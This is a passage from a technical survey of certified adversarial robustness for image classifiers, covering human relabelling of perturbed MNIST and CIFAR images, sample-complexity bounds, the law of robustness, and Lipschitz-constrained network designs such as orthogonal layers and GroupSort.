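| About 26 pixels, by any amount | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Each automated row is based on 100 images. The earlier paper's text gives 48% and 14% for the top two rows when at least 70% of people had to agree on the new label. The higher figures in the table probably count every image whose most common label changed.

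Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automated images at that distance, which is consistent with its certificate. But its labels matched the people's labels on only 63% of those images, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it is wrong to assume that every image in the ball has the same true label as the image at its centre.

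No MNIST training image lies within 0.8 of a test image with a different label, but people in these experiments saw a different digit in altered test images only 0.3 from the originals. If we add those images to the dataset with the labels people gave them, the separation falls from 0.737 to at most 0.3, and the radius we can certify at every example falls from 0.369 to at most 0.15. Liu and Hansen predict this shrinkage, but ordinary data collection might never reveal it. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite number of them would not include the altered images. The measured separation may therefore hold for images from the dataset's source but not for all the images that people can label.

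The problem occurs at smaller distances in photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked the strongest CIFAR-10 network they could train, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those images, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of the 727, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. The researchers estimated average human accuracy at about 90%, assuming that people would label all the other images correctly.

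The panel had only three labellers, all from the research team, and some of the images were hard to recognise even before the attack. Still, 8/255 is less than a third of 27/255, which is half the measured separation. A network that kept its original label on all of these images would score better on the benchmark but agree less with people.

### What a norm can capture

A norm measures how much an image's pixels change, but one change can matter far more than another of the same size. Jacobsen and colleagues made a barely visible change to a photograph of a tennis ball, with an ℓ2 length of 24.3, and separately replaced the tennis ball with a strawberry, a change of length 23.2. Any ℓ2 ball around the original photograph that is large enough to include the barely visible change therefore also includes the strawberry.

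With digits, too, a change that alters the class can be smaller than one that preserves it. Tramèr and colleagues turn a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, an ℓ2 distance of at most 4.5. Moving a white stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels completely, a distance of 6.3, but the image still shows the same digit.

A distance is aligned with the true labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. No simple norm does this for natural images, and finding an aligned distance is provably as hard as the classification task. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, we could classify every image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

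A norm is still suitable for small disturbances such as sensor noise, as long as the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest image with a different true label. That distance varies from image to image, and Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than other pairs. A single radius for a whole dataset can therefore be too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

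A network made robust at too large a radius more often misses real changes of class. Among the automatically generated images at ℓ∞ distance 0.4 that people gave a new label, an undefended network gave the new label to 51%, and a network designed to resist ℓ∞ disturbances gave it to 8%. Tramèr and colleagues tried to correct this by also rotating and shifting the digits during training, which teaches the network some changes that don't affect the label. The labels from these networks matched people's more often, but networks trained for large ℓ∞ distances still did worse than the undefended one.

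## What learning a robust extension costs

On CIFAR-10, even random labels have a robust extension, so fitting the training labels robustly is little evidence that the points between the training examples are labeled correctly. Labeling those points correctly requires enough examples, and representing the extension as a network requires enough parameters and a training method that can find them.

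### How many examples the nearest neighbour needs

A nearest-neighbour classifier does well when the nearest example is close enough to have the same label. Kontorovich and Weiss prove that with n examples its expected error is at most

2 · (lowest possible error) + 4L / n^(1/(D+1)).

A classifier that always returns the most probable label has the lowest possible error. L is the Lipschitz constant of the label probabilities, not of a score map. D is the doubling dimension of the input space, which means that 2^D balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball. The bound assumes that no two inputs are more than 1 apart, and it holds for any number of labels.

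The factor of 2 comes from noisy labels. Suppose there are two classes and 10% of labels are wrong at random. The best classifier disagrees with 10% of new labels. The nearest-neighbour classifier disagrees when exactly one of the new label and the neighbour's label is wrong, which happens 2 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 18% of the time. More data does not reduce this part of the error.

More data shrinks the second term, but slowly. Halving it takes 2^(D+1) times as many examples, or 2,048 times for D = 10. Someone with 50,000 examples would need about 102 million.

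The ten-dimensional unit cube with ℓ∞ distance has D = 10. Suppose the labels are certain and different classes are 0.5 apart. The label probabilities then change from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.5, so L is 2 and the second term is 8/n^(1/11). The bound is uninformative until this term drops below 1, which takes about 8.6 billion examples.

The bound is loose for many distributions, but some problems are this hard. Suppose a coin toss determines the label of each of the 3^10 = 59,049 points on a grid with spacing 0.5 in this cube. Points with different labels are at least 0.5 apart, so an extension certifies a radius of 0.25 at every example. But a learner who has seen fewer than half of the points has to guess the labels of the others, and gets at least a quarter of all labels wrong on average.

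### What a margin adds

*Efficient Classification for Metric Data* gives a bound that falls much faster once there is enough data. Suppose a score with Lipschitz constant L is at least 1 on every positive example and at most −1 on every negative one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the share of new inputs it mislabels is at most

(2/n) · (V · log₂(34en/V) · log₂(578n) + log₂(4/δ)), with V ≤ (16L · diameter)^D.

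V is the fat-shattering dimension, the largest number of points on which scores with this Lipschitz constant can produce every labelling with a fixed margin. V is finite because a score with a limited slope can separate two points by that margin only if they are far enough apart, and a bounded space can hold only finitely many points that far apart.

Ignoring logarithms, halving this bound takes twice as many examples instead of 2,048 times as many. But n first has to exceed V, which grows exponentially with the dimension. In the cube with classes 0.5 apart, coding the classes as −1 and +1 gives L = 4, so V can be as large as 64^10, or about 10^18. The table compares the two bounds for this case.

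| Examples | Nearest-neighbour bound | Margin bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.99 | Above 1 |
| 10^22 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 10^24 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

No dataset is anywhere near this large, so neither bound is useful as a numerical guarantee here, but both help show what to change. A second version of the margin bound allows k mistakes on the sample. It adds k/n to the bound and replaces the rest with a term that shrinks like √(V/n). For D = 10, halving L divides the limit on V by 1,024, and so divides that term by about 32. Dropping a few examples is therefore worthwhile if it doubles the separation, which halves L. The paper uses this bound to decide how many to drop.

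Kontorovich and Weiss obtain a margin bound for K labels that grows only with the logarithm of K, whereas the best earlier bounds grew with the square root of K. Going from 10 to 1,000 labels multiplies the logarithm by 3 and the square root by 10. They achieve the slower growth by using the star with one arm per label, which records only the winning label and its lead at each input instead of K separate scores.

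These bounds count mistakes on undisturbed inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows with a short calculation that robustness at the training examples does not carry over to new ones if the score has fitted noise. If a score has Lipschitz constant L and mean squared error T on the training labels, disturbances of length e can raise its training error to at most (√T + L · e)². On new inputs, its error is at least the variance of the label noise, even without a disturbance. If 10% of the labels −1 and +1 are flipped, that variance is 0.36. A score that fits the training labels perfectly with L · e = 0.2 therefore has a worst-case training error of at most 0.04 but an error of at least 0.36 on new inputs.

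### Parameters for fitting separated examples

The nearest-neighbour classifier stores every example, or n · d numbers for n examples with d coordinates each. A network might need fewer. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) ask how many parameters a network with activation max(0, t) needs to give the right label everywhere within a distance μ of each example. The answer depends on ρ, which is μ divided by half the separation and must be below 1.

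Without any robustness, roughly √n parameters are enough, plus those applied directly to the input. Kim and colleagues prove that this number is still enough, up to logarithmic factors, for ρ up to 1/(5n√d). For data the size of CIFAR-10, that bound is less than a ten-millionth of half the separation, so this many parameters are enough only for robustness at distances too small to matter.

At larger ratios, some datasets require a first layer with at least ρ² · min(n − 1, d) neurons. One such dataset has an example with one label at the origin and d examples with the other label at the unit vectors e₁, …, e_d. The separation is 1, so μ is ρ/2. The output of a first layer with m neurons depends only on the projection of the input onto a space of at most m dimensions. After projection, the ball of radius μ around each eᵢ must not overlap the ball around the origin, or the first layer would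 give the same output for two inputs that need different labels. So every projected eᵢ has length at least ρ. The squares of these d lengths add up to the dimension of the space, which is at most m, so m ≥ ρ²d.

CIFAR-10 images have 32 · 32 · 3 = 3,072 coordinates. For ρ = 0.5, the worst case in this dimension requires at least 768 neurons and about 2.4 million first-layer weights. Kim and colleagues' best construction for this range uses on the order of n · d² · ρ⁴ parameters, or about 29 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The true worst case lies between these two parameter counts. Particular datasets can need far fewer parameters. For example, two classes on either side of a wide flat gap need only about d.

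### The law of robustness

Kim and colleagues' labels are arbitrary but the examples are separated by a known amount. A different line of work assumes random inputs and noisy labels. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved what they call a universal law of robustness for scores that predict real numbers. If a score from a family with p parameters fits n noisy values more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order

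√(nd/p).

About n parameters are enough to fit n values, but keeping the Lipschitz constant L near 1 takes about n · d, where d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of dimension 3,072, so n · d is 153.6 million. With only 50,000 parameters, L would be at least on the order of √3,072, or about 55.

The law needs the parameters to have moderate size and to affect the score smoothly. It also needs isoperimetry, an assumption about the inputs. A distribution satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded score F with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

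the probability that F(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)).

Gaussian distributions and the uniform distribution on a sphere both satisfy this. With d = 3,072 and c = L = 1, a score differs from its average by 0.1 or more with probability below one in two million. A score with a small Lipschitz constant is therefore almost constant over most of the inputs.

This makes noise hard to fit. For a fixed score to match n random labels noticeably better than chance, it has to deviate from its average in the right direction at many inputs. By isoperimetry, the probability of this is about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A family with p parameters behaves like a collection of about e^p scores, so the probability that any of them matches the labels this well is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least of the order nd/L², which is the bound in the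 law.

Without isoperimetry, the proven requirements are much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that about n parameters may be enough on general distributions. For arbitrary bounded distributions, More and colleagues cite a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d). The bound holds because n points in a bounded region cannot all be far apart, and noise will give some close pairs opposite labels. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound barely restricts L. If the images occupied only 20 dimensions, n^(1/d) would be 1.7.

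### The version for classifiers

Bubeck and Sellke's law does not apply to a classifier's labels, which have no Lipschitz constant. Applying it to the scores does not help either, because the label depends only on their sign, so their scale is arbitrary.

von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability S, the average boundary distance. They start with a finite collection of two-label classifiers and let p be the natural logarithm of their number, with p ≥ n. This p plays the part of the parameter count. Storing each parameter in 32 bits, for instance, gives at most 22 units of p per parameter, so any network on a computer belongs to such a collection.

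Suppose the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, every classifier in the collection has an error of at least ε on new inputs, and n is large enough compared with 1/ε². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier whose training error is at least ε below the lowest error achievable on new inputs has a class stability below the larger of

(3A/ε) · √(cp/(nd)) and √((8c/d) · log(6A/ε)),

where A is a universal constant. (This version also requires a path-connected domain and a closed set of inputs labelled +1.) For large d the second limit is small, so a fixed stability S requires p to be at least (εS/3A)² · nd/c. That is the sense in which fitting noisy labels stably takes about n · d parameters.

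The proof of a slightly weaker version uses a Lipschitz extension. Among inputs whose boundary distance is more than S/2, differently labelled ones are more than S/2 apart, so the labels −1 and +1 have a Lipschitz constant of at most 4/S on these inputs. The McShane–Whitney formulas extend the labels to a score on the whole space with the same constant, and the argument behind Bubeck and Sellke's law limits how well such scores can fit noise. The extension may disagree with the classifier on the inputs left out, but these are rare because the boundary distance is itself a Lipschitz function and, by isoperimetry, rarely falls below half its average.

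The noise condition is essential. If a flat boundary separates the true classes and all the labels are correct, a linear classifier with d + 1 parameters fits any number of examples. The law does not apply here, because the collection contains a classifier with zero error. The condition can also hold for correct labels, but only if the networks in the collection cannot represent the true classes.

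Isoperimetry also limits how stable a classifier can be, however large the classifier is. On the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary through the centre gives each label to half of the inputs, and the average distance to it is only about 0.014. No other even split has a much larger average distance. On a convex domain, the signed distance to the boundary has Lipschitz constant 1, so isoperimetry keeps it close to its average, which must be near zero when both signs are equally common. Class stability is therefore at most about 4.2 · √(c/d).

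For every p ≥ n, the law's limit is also at least of this order, so the law adds little for classifiers that use both labels often. It mainly restricts classifiers that give nearly every input the same label and make exceptions close to certain training examples. Such a classifier can fit noise and still have a large average boundary distance, because most inputs are far from all the exceptions. The obvious way to build one is to store the positions of the exceptions, which takes about n · d numbers for up to n positions with d coordinates each.

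### From finite to infinite collections

Networks with real-valued parameters form an infinite collection, so the usual method is to lay a fine grid over the parameter space, apply the finite result to the grid, and argue that every other network is close to one on the grid. The last step can fail for classifiers. Von Berg and colleagues give the example of the scores w · tanh(x), where the parameters w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 are close but the two scores have opposite signs at every input except 0. Each classifier has a single boundary point, so high class stability does not prevent this failure.

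They therefore measure stability from the scores. For a score g with Lipschitz constant L(g), the normalised co-stability is

the average of |g(x)| / L(g).

With two labels, this is the average certified radius, which is at most the class stability. The law for infinite collections has the same form as before, except that the average certified radius replaces S and the grid adds a logarithmic factor. It again implies that about n · d parameters are necessary.

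The requirement that the average of |g(x)| itself stay above some positive level excludes the tanh example. Dividing by L(g) does not exclude it, because w cancels. The grid must also be fine compared with that level. As printed, the final corollary allows any grid spacing, and a very coarse grid would make the term containing p vanish. The theorem from which the corollary follows has a further term that rules this out.

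### What the experiments test

Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths until they fitted at least 99% of the training labels:

- fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048, on MNIST and CIFAR-10;
- convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024, on CIFAR-10;
- fully connected networks on MNIST whose neurons output only 0 or 1, so that even the scores jump.

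The experiments estimated class stability by running several ℓ2 attacks on each test image and recording the length of the shortest perturbation that changed the label, or 2.0 if none up to that length did. They estimated normalised co-stability by dividing the average margin by an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, both measures rose with width and followed test accuracy, while the usual norms of the weights did not. The pattern for class stability also held for the convolutional networks and for those with discontinuous scores.

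The increase fits the theory but does not test the figure of n · d. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks with eight hidden layers had between about 1.2 million and 36 million parameters. The smallest had width 256, since width 128 never reached 99%. Even the largest had less than a quarter of n · d, which is 153.6 million here. The law sets an upper limit on stability, so a rise in stability below that limit cannot show that the limit is right. These networks were also correct on only about 50% of test images, so the labels that stayed stable were often wrong.

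A successful attack can only overstate the distance to the boundary, while a failed attack is recorded as 2.0, which understates it. Fewer than 10% of the attacks failed, mostly on the largest networks. The resulting values are lower bounds only for the images on which every attack failed, although von Berg and colleagues describe them as conservative lower bounds in general.

Training time also affects stability. On MNIST, the stability of the networks with eight hidden layers at first fell with width. Narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99%, while the widest needed only two, and further training tends to increase margins. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. A separate run went up to width 16,384, or about 1.9 billion parameters (40 times n · d for MNIST), and stability again rose with size at these large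 widths.

A test on artificial Gaussian data varied the isoperimetry constant c. Stability rose with width and then levelled off when c was small, but it fluctuated and fell for the widest networks when c was large. Von Berg and colleagues say that confirming this would require testing more widths and harder data. It is not yet known whether real images satisfy isoperimetry with a useful constant.

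### When a stable network exists but has a different size

Even with enough data and parameters, someone has to find the network. In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove two theorems about finding networks built from max(0, t). The meaning of these theorems depends on what is chosen first.

The first theorem starts with uncountably many ways of labelling the d-dimensional unit cube with 0 and 1, for any fixed d ≥ 2. For each of these labellings, every norm and every ε > 0, there are uncountably many input distributions with the following property. Choose any network dimensions with at least one hidden layer, any α between 0 and 1 and any positive whole number q. Then draw r training and s validation inputs such that

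r + s ≥ C · max(α⁻³, (q · P)^(3/2)),

where C is a constant and P is the product, over all hidden layers, of the width plus one. With probability above 1 − α, three things are true:

- Some network with the chosen dimensions minimises the training cost and labels all r + s inputs correctly.
- For every network with those dimensions, a single disturbance shorter than ε, which changes at most two coordinates, puts the output at least 1/2 away from the correct label for at least q of the inputs.
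- A network with other dimensions gives the correct label everywhere within an ℓ∞ distance of ε from all the inputs, provided that ε is at most (C · max(r, s)/α)⁻⁴.

The labels in the proof alternate between 0 and 1 in ever narrower strips along the first coordinate. The second coordinate is 0 for examples with one label and a tiny positive number for the others. A network can classify every example correctly using the second coordinate, but a tiny disturbance erases that information. Using the first coordinate would be stable, but the output would have to change direction at every strip, and the output of a fixed-size network can do this only a limited number of times.

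Training fails here because the network is too small, much as Leino's small networks could not round off a corner. No training method, including adversarial training, could succeed with the chosen dimensions. The nearest-neighbour classifier avoids the problem because it grows with the data, and it is stable within half the separation.

The size condition limits the theorem's practical use. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons and q = 1, the right-hand side of the condition is at least about a million times C. For eight layers of 256 neurons, it is about 10^29 times C, which is larger than any dataset. The theorem also guarantees stability only over tiny distances. If C were 1, the guarantee for 10,000 training inputs, at most 10,000 validation inputs, and α = 0.1 would extend only to a distance of 10^−20.

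### When no algorithm finds the network

The second theorem is about computation and again holds for uncountably many labellings. For each labelling, it covers any network dimensions, at least 3P training inputs, any suitable cost function, any algorithm (including randomised ones) and any probability below 1/2. For every such choice, there are uncountably many training sets for which a network minimising the cost exists, but the algorithm fails with more than the chosen probability to compute even that network's outputs on the training inputs to within about 1/4.

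The algorithm can read the inputs to any desired accuracy, but never exactly. In the construction, a network of the given size can fit the labels perfectly if the second coordinate is positive, however small, but no such network can if it is exactly 0, when the examples lie on a line. However accurately the algorithm reads the inputs, it may be unable to distinguish these cases.

The theorem proves that every algorithm fails on some training sets, which is weaker than proving that all algorithms fail on the same one. It concerns the best network of a fixed size. The distance scores of Kontorovich and Weiss avoid this difficulty, because an error of 0.001 in the positions of the examples changes each score by at most 0.001.

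### When the training loss cannot tell two networks apart

*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) shows that a trained network can be unstable even when its architecture is large enough for a stable one. The paper considers a fixed architecture whose first layer has at least twice as many neurons as the input has coordinates. For uncountably many distributions, all with a positive distance between the classes, this architecture contains both a stable and an unstable network, each with zero loss on all the training and validation data.

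For a sample of M inputs and any q between 0 and 1/2, the unstable network is unstable on at least (1/2 − q)M of them, rounded down, with probability at least 1 − e^(−2q²M). For example, with 10,000 inputs and q = 0.02, it is unstable on at least 4,800 inputs with a probability of 99.97%. The disturbances can be arbitrarily short. An attacker doesn't have to search for them, because in n dimensions a random disturbance changes the label of such an input with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n).

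These numbers follow from the geometry of a cube. The unstable network gives one label to every point inside the cube or on its surface, and about half of the data lie exactly at the corners. A random step from a corner stays inside the cube only if all n coordinates move inwards, which has probability 2^(−n). A network that uses a slightly larger cube instead is stable at the same points. Both networks have zero loss, because the loss depends only on the labels at the data points.

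The parameters of the two networks can be arbitrarily close, since scaling the scores down brings the parameters closer together. This scaling also shrinks the Lipschitz constant, which is why the paper warns that a small constant alone does not ensure robustness. A certificate still distinguishes the networks. The score is exactly zero at a corner of the smaller cube, so the certified radius there is zero whatever the Lipschitz constant.

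According to the last part of the theorem, for some distributions a network is stable on all M sampled inputs with probability (1 − k/2^(n+1))^M but unstable on a new input with probability k/2^(n+1), where k depends on the distribution. The paper concludes that certifying the sample gives no assurance about future inputs, and that reducing the risk would take a sample exponentially large in n.

If a random sample of 50,000 inputs contains no unstable ones, that is good evidence that fewer than 3 in 50,000 inputs from the same distribution are unstable, because at that rate the sample would contain at least one about 95% of the time. This evidence doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the input or the distribution changes, but a Lipschitz certifier can still check each new input as it arrives.

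## Neural networks with a known Lipschitz constant

To check each new input, a certifier needs a score map with a known Lipschitz constant. The explicit extensions are impractical for large image problems because they either store every example or need the distance to a boundary that nobody can describe. Engineers instead build neural networks from layers with known Lipschitz constants and train them to give the right label by a wide margin.

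### Multiplying the layers' constants

Suppose the first layer of a network has Lipschitz constant L₁ and the second has L₂. If the input moves by e, the first layer's output moves by at most L₁e, and the second layer's output by at most L₂L₁e. By the same reasoning, the constant of the whole network is at most the product of all the layers' constants.

Each layer's Lipschitz constant is easy to bound. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector, so its ℓ2 constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The activation max(0, t) has constant 1. But finding the exact constant of the whole network is NP-hard.

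The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's Lipschitz constant, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose one layer turns (u, v) into (2u, v/2), the activation max(0, t) follows, and the next layer halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The result is (max(0, u), max(0, v)), which has constant 1. Both matrices have spectral norm 2, so the product is 4. Ten such pairs in a row still have constant 1, but the product exceeds a million. This effect helps explain the enormous product that Delattre and colleagues found for an ordinary ResNet-110.

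The activation is a second reason the product of the layers' norms can exceed the network's Lipschitz constant. A network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where at most one term is positive at any input. The product is calculated as if both terms could change at once, so it is 2, while the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1.

### An orthogonal layer

A square matrix is orthogonal if it preserves the length of every vector. A chain of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly the product of the layers' constants, which is 1.

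Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm would also give every layer a constant of 1, but the layers would still shrink inputs in most directions. *LipSSD* builds an object detector from layers with constant 1 and keeps all the stretching factors close to 1, because shrinking weakens the gradients that training relies on. A factor of 0.9 leaves 12% of a signal after 20 layers. In *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025), a 12-layer network with vanishing gradients separated two groups of points with only 51% accuracy.

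Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and V is a matrix with linearly independent columns. Training adjusts the entries of V freely, and W is always orthogonal.

The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector x onto the space spanned by the columns of V. If a is the projection and b = x − a is the remainder, then Wx = x − 2a = b − a, so W reverses a and leaves b unchanged. Since a and b are perpendicular, Wx has the same length as x.

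For example, if V is the single column (1, 2), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It sends (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.8), which also has length 1.

V needs fewer columns than rows, because a square V always gives W = −I, which training could not change. Each layer of this kind is a reflection, so one layer cannot rotate the plane by 90 degrees, but two in succession can.

Convolutional layers apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. An orthogonal kernel doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. Lai and colleagues apply their formula to each of these matrices and then transform back.

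*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids both the formula and the convolution. Its training method moves W directly from one orthogonal matrix to another by multiplying it by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. In the plane, exp(A) is a rotation. When A is small enough, the method uses I + A + A²/2 instead to save time. For a rotation of 0.03 radians, this approximation lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million, which could add up to 1% over 100,000 updates. The method therefore replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the data.

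LipNeXt shifts some of its channels by one position to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues chose shifts because a single-channel convolution with a small kernel preserves all distances only if the kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1.

The activation also affects the gradients. The function max(0, t) replaces negative numbers with 0, while MinMax only reorders each pair of numbers and so preserves the vector's length. LipNeXt takes the absolute values of some coordinates, an operation closely related to MinMax. An orthogonal matrix can turn a pair (a, b) into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the second number and then applying the inverse matrix gives the larger and smaller of a and b.

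### Training for a margin

A network with constant 1 can still have tiny margins and therefore useless certificates. The training loss has to reward a large lead for the true label. The hinge loss does this directly. If m is the true label's lead and ε is the desired radius, the ℓ2 version is

max(0, √2 · L · ε − m).

With L = 1 and ε = 0.141, the loss falls to zero once the lead reaches 0.2, so training can concentrate on the examples whose lead is still below that.

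Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has a temperature setting τ that needs adjusting for these networks. With labels y = ±1 and a single score F, the loss is −log σ(τyF), where σ is the logistic function. Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the poor accuracy reported for networks with Lipschitz constant 1 to leaving τ at its default value of 1.

Each example influences training in proportion to σ(−τyF). With τ = 1, this factor is 0.45 for a correctly classified example whose score is 0.2 from zero and 0.55 for a misclassified one at the same distance, so enlarging a margin gets almost as much weight as fixing a mistake. With τ = 20, the factors are 0.02 and 0.98. An ordinary network can get the same effect by scaling up its scores, but a network with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot.

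With a suitable temperature τ, a small network of 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average signed score, and Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time, even when the classes do not overlap. The temperature therefore controls the trade-off between accuracy and certificate size.

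Leino and colleagues' GloRo networks make certification part of the classification task by adding a "not certified" score to the class scores. Training applies cross-entropy to all the scores, which pushes the true label's score above the "not certified" score as well as the scores of the other labels.

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for the true label and 1.7 and 0.4 for the others, and no other label can gain more than 0.2 on the true label within ε. The extra class then scores 1.7 + 0.2 = 1.9, which is below 2.0, so the classifier certifies the label. Because the gap is only 0.1, the extra class raises the loss from 0.66 to 1.05. Training can reduce the loss by increasing the true label's lead or by reducing the Lipschitz constants, which GloRo networks do not fix in advance. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt with a later variant that adjusts the other labels' scores instead of adding a class.

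Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every example a large margin, so it should not use capacity on examples that already have one. Their loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true label after an adjustment for the desired margin. If β were 2, an example with p = 0.9 would keep 1% of its cross-entropy.

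This raised the median certified radius on CIFAR-100 from 0.258 to 0.284, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.141 from 35.3% to 36.6%. On CIFAR-10, the larger network's certified accuracy rose by 0.4 points at a radius of 0.141 but fell by 0.5 points at 0.424.

### What a small constant excludes

A limit on the slope of the scores does not limit the shape of the decision boundary, as the Koch snowflake showed. Béthune and colleagues explain that this is because dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same labels. They also prove that if two classes are a positive distance apart, some network with constant 1 labels them without error. In an experiment, a network with constant 1 fitted random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy.

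This argument uses the true constant, but certification usually relies on an upper bound. Dividing the scores by a bound that is 1,000 times too large also preserves the labels, but it makes the certified radii 1,000 times smaller than the true constant would give. In practice, certified robustness therefore depends on which scores a network can represent while its computed bound stays small.

For networks that use max(0, t), *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* uses the product bound k in ℓ∞ to limit how much the score's slope can change along a straight line followed at unit speed. The sizes of all the changes in slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends, add up to at most 2k.

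For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and the end slopes are −1 and 1, so their absolute values total 4 and k is at least half of that, or 2. A zigzag with n corners and slopes of ±1 has a total of 2n + 2, so k is at least n + 1. With nine corners, k is at least 10, so the certified radii are at most a tenth of what the true Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow.

The paper's argument for extending this limit to ℓ2 relies on an inequality between matrix norms that fails for some matrices, including the single column (1, 1). But Brau and colleagues cite a related result of Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) that networks of this kind cannot represent |x| while preserving the length of the gradient.

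Other activations that act on one number at a time do not solve the problem in ℓ∞. Zhang and colleagues take examples from the corners of a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Any two corners are 1 apart, so the nearest-neighbour classifier certifies a radius of 1/2. But for some simple labellings, no standard network with layer norms of at most 1 can certify more than 1/(2d) at every example.

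A linear score shows where the factor of d comes from. Suppose the origin has one label and the corners e₁, …, e_d have the other. The score rises by the i-th weight between the origin and eᵢ. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so for at least one corner the rise is at most 1/d. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, the limit on the radius is about 0.0006.

### Networks that can approximate every such score

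The GroupSort activation divides its inputs into groups and sorts each group. MinMax is the version with groups of two. According to *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020), Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that GroupSort networks with suitably bounded weights can approximate any real-valued function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed and bounded set.

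The approximating networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a GroupSort network can certify nearly the whole distance to a two-label boundary. Closeness in value alone does not ensure a constant this small, and Liu and Hansen's interpolation theorem does not guarantee one either.

The proof builds the approximation from maxima and minima, much as the McShane–Whitney formulas do. It starts with a family of functions with Lipschitz constant 1 that contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. For any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between them, the family must also contain a function that takes those values at those points.

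Let g be the target, η > 0 the allowed error, and x a fixed point. For each point y, some member of the family equals g at both x and y, and it is below g + η in a neighbourhood of y. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the whole set, so the minimum of the corresponding members is below g + η everywhere. This minimum still equals g at x, so it is above g − η in a neighbourhood of x. Repeating this for finitely many x whose neighbourhoods cover the set, and taking the maximum of the resulting minima, gives a member of the family within η of g everywhere.

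The number of maxima and minima has no fixed limit, so the network may have to be deep. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts this with the classical approximation theorem for unconstrained networks, where two layers are enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that under the ℓ∞ norm some functions require a MinMax network with depth proportional to d. Two layers are enough if each neuron instead computes an ℓ∞ distance.

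The theorem also covers different networks from those people usually train for ℓ2. It requires the absolute values of the weights in each row of every matrix after the first layer to add up to at most 1. The matrix for a 45-degree rotation is orthogonal but fails this condition, because the absolute values in each of its rows add up to √2. Brau and colleagues therefore warn that the result does not transfer directly to ℓ2.

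*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025), by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, shows that max(0, t) is sufficient after all if the layers have a different form. A residual layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. One type with constant 1 computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ max(0, Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and max acts on each coordinate. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the result is x − 2 max(0, x), which equals −|x|. One layer with a known constant of 1 therefore represents the function that the product bound had excluded, apart from its sign.

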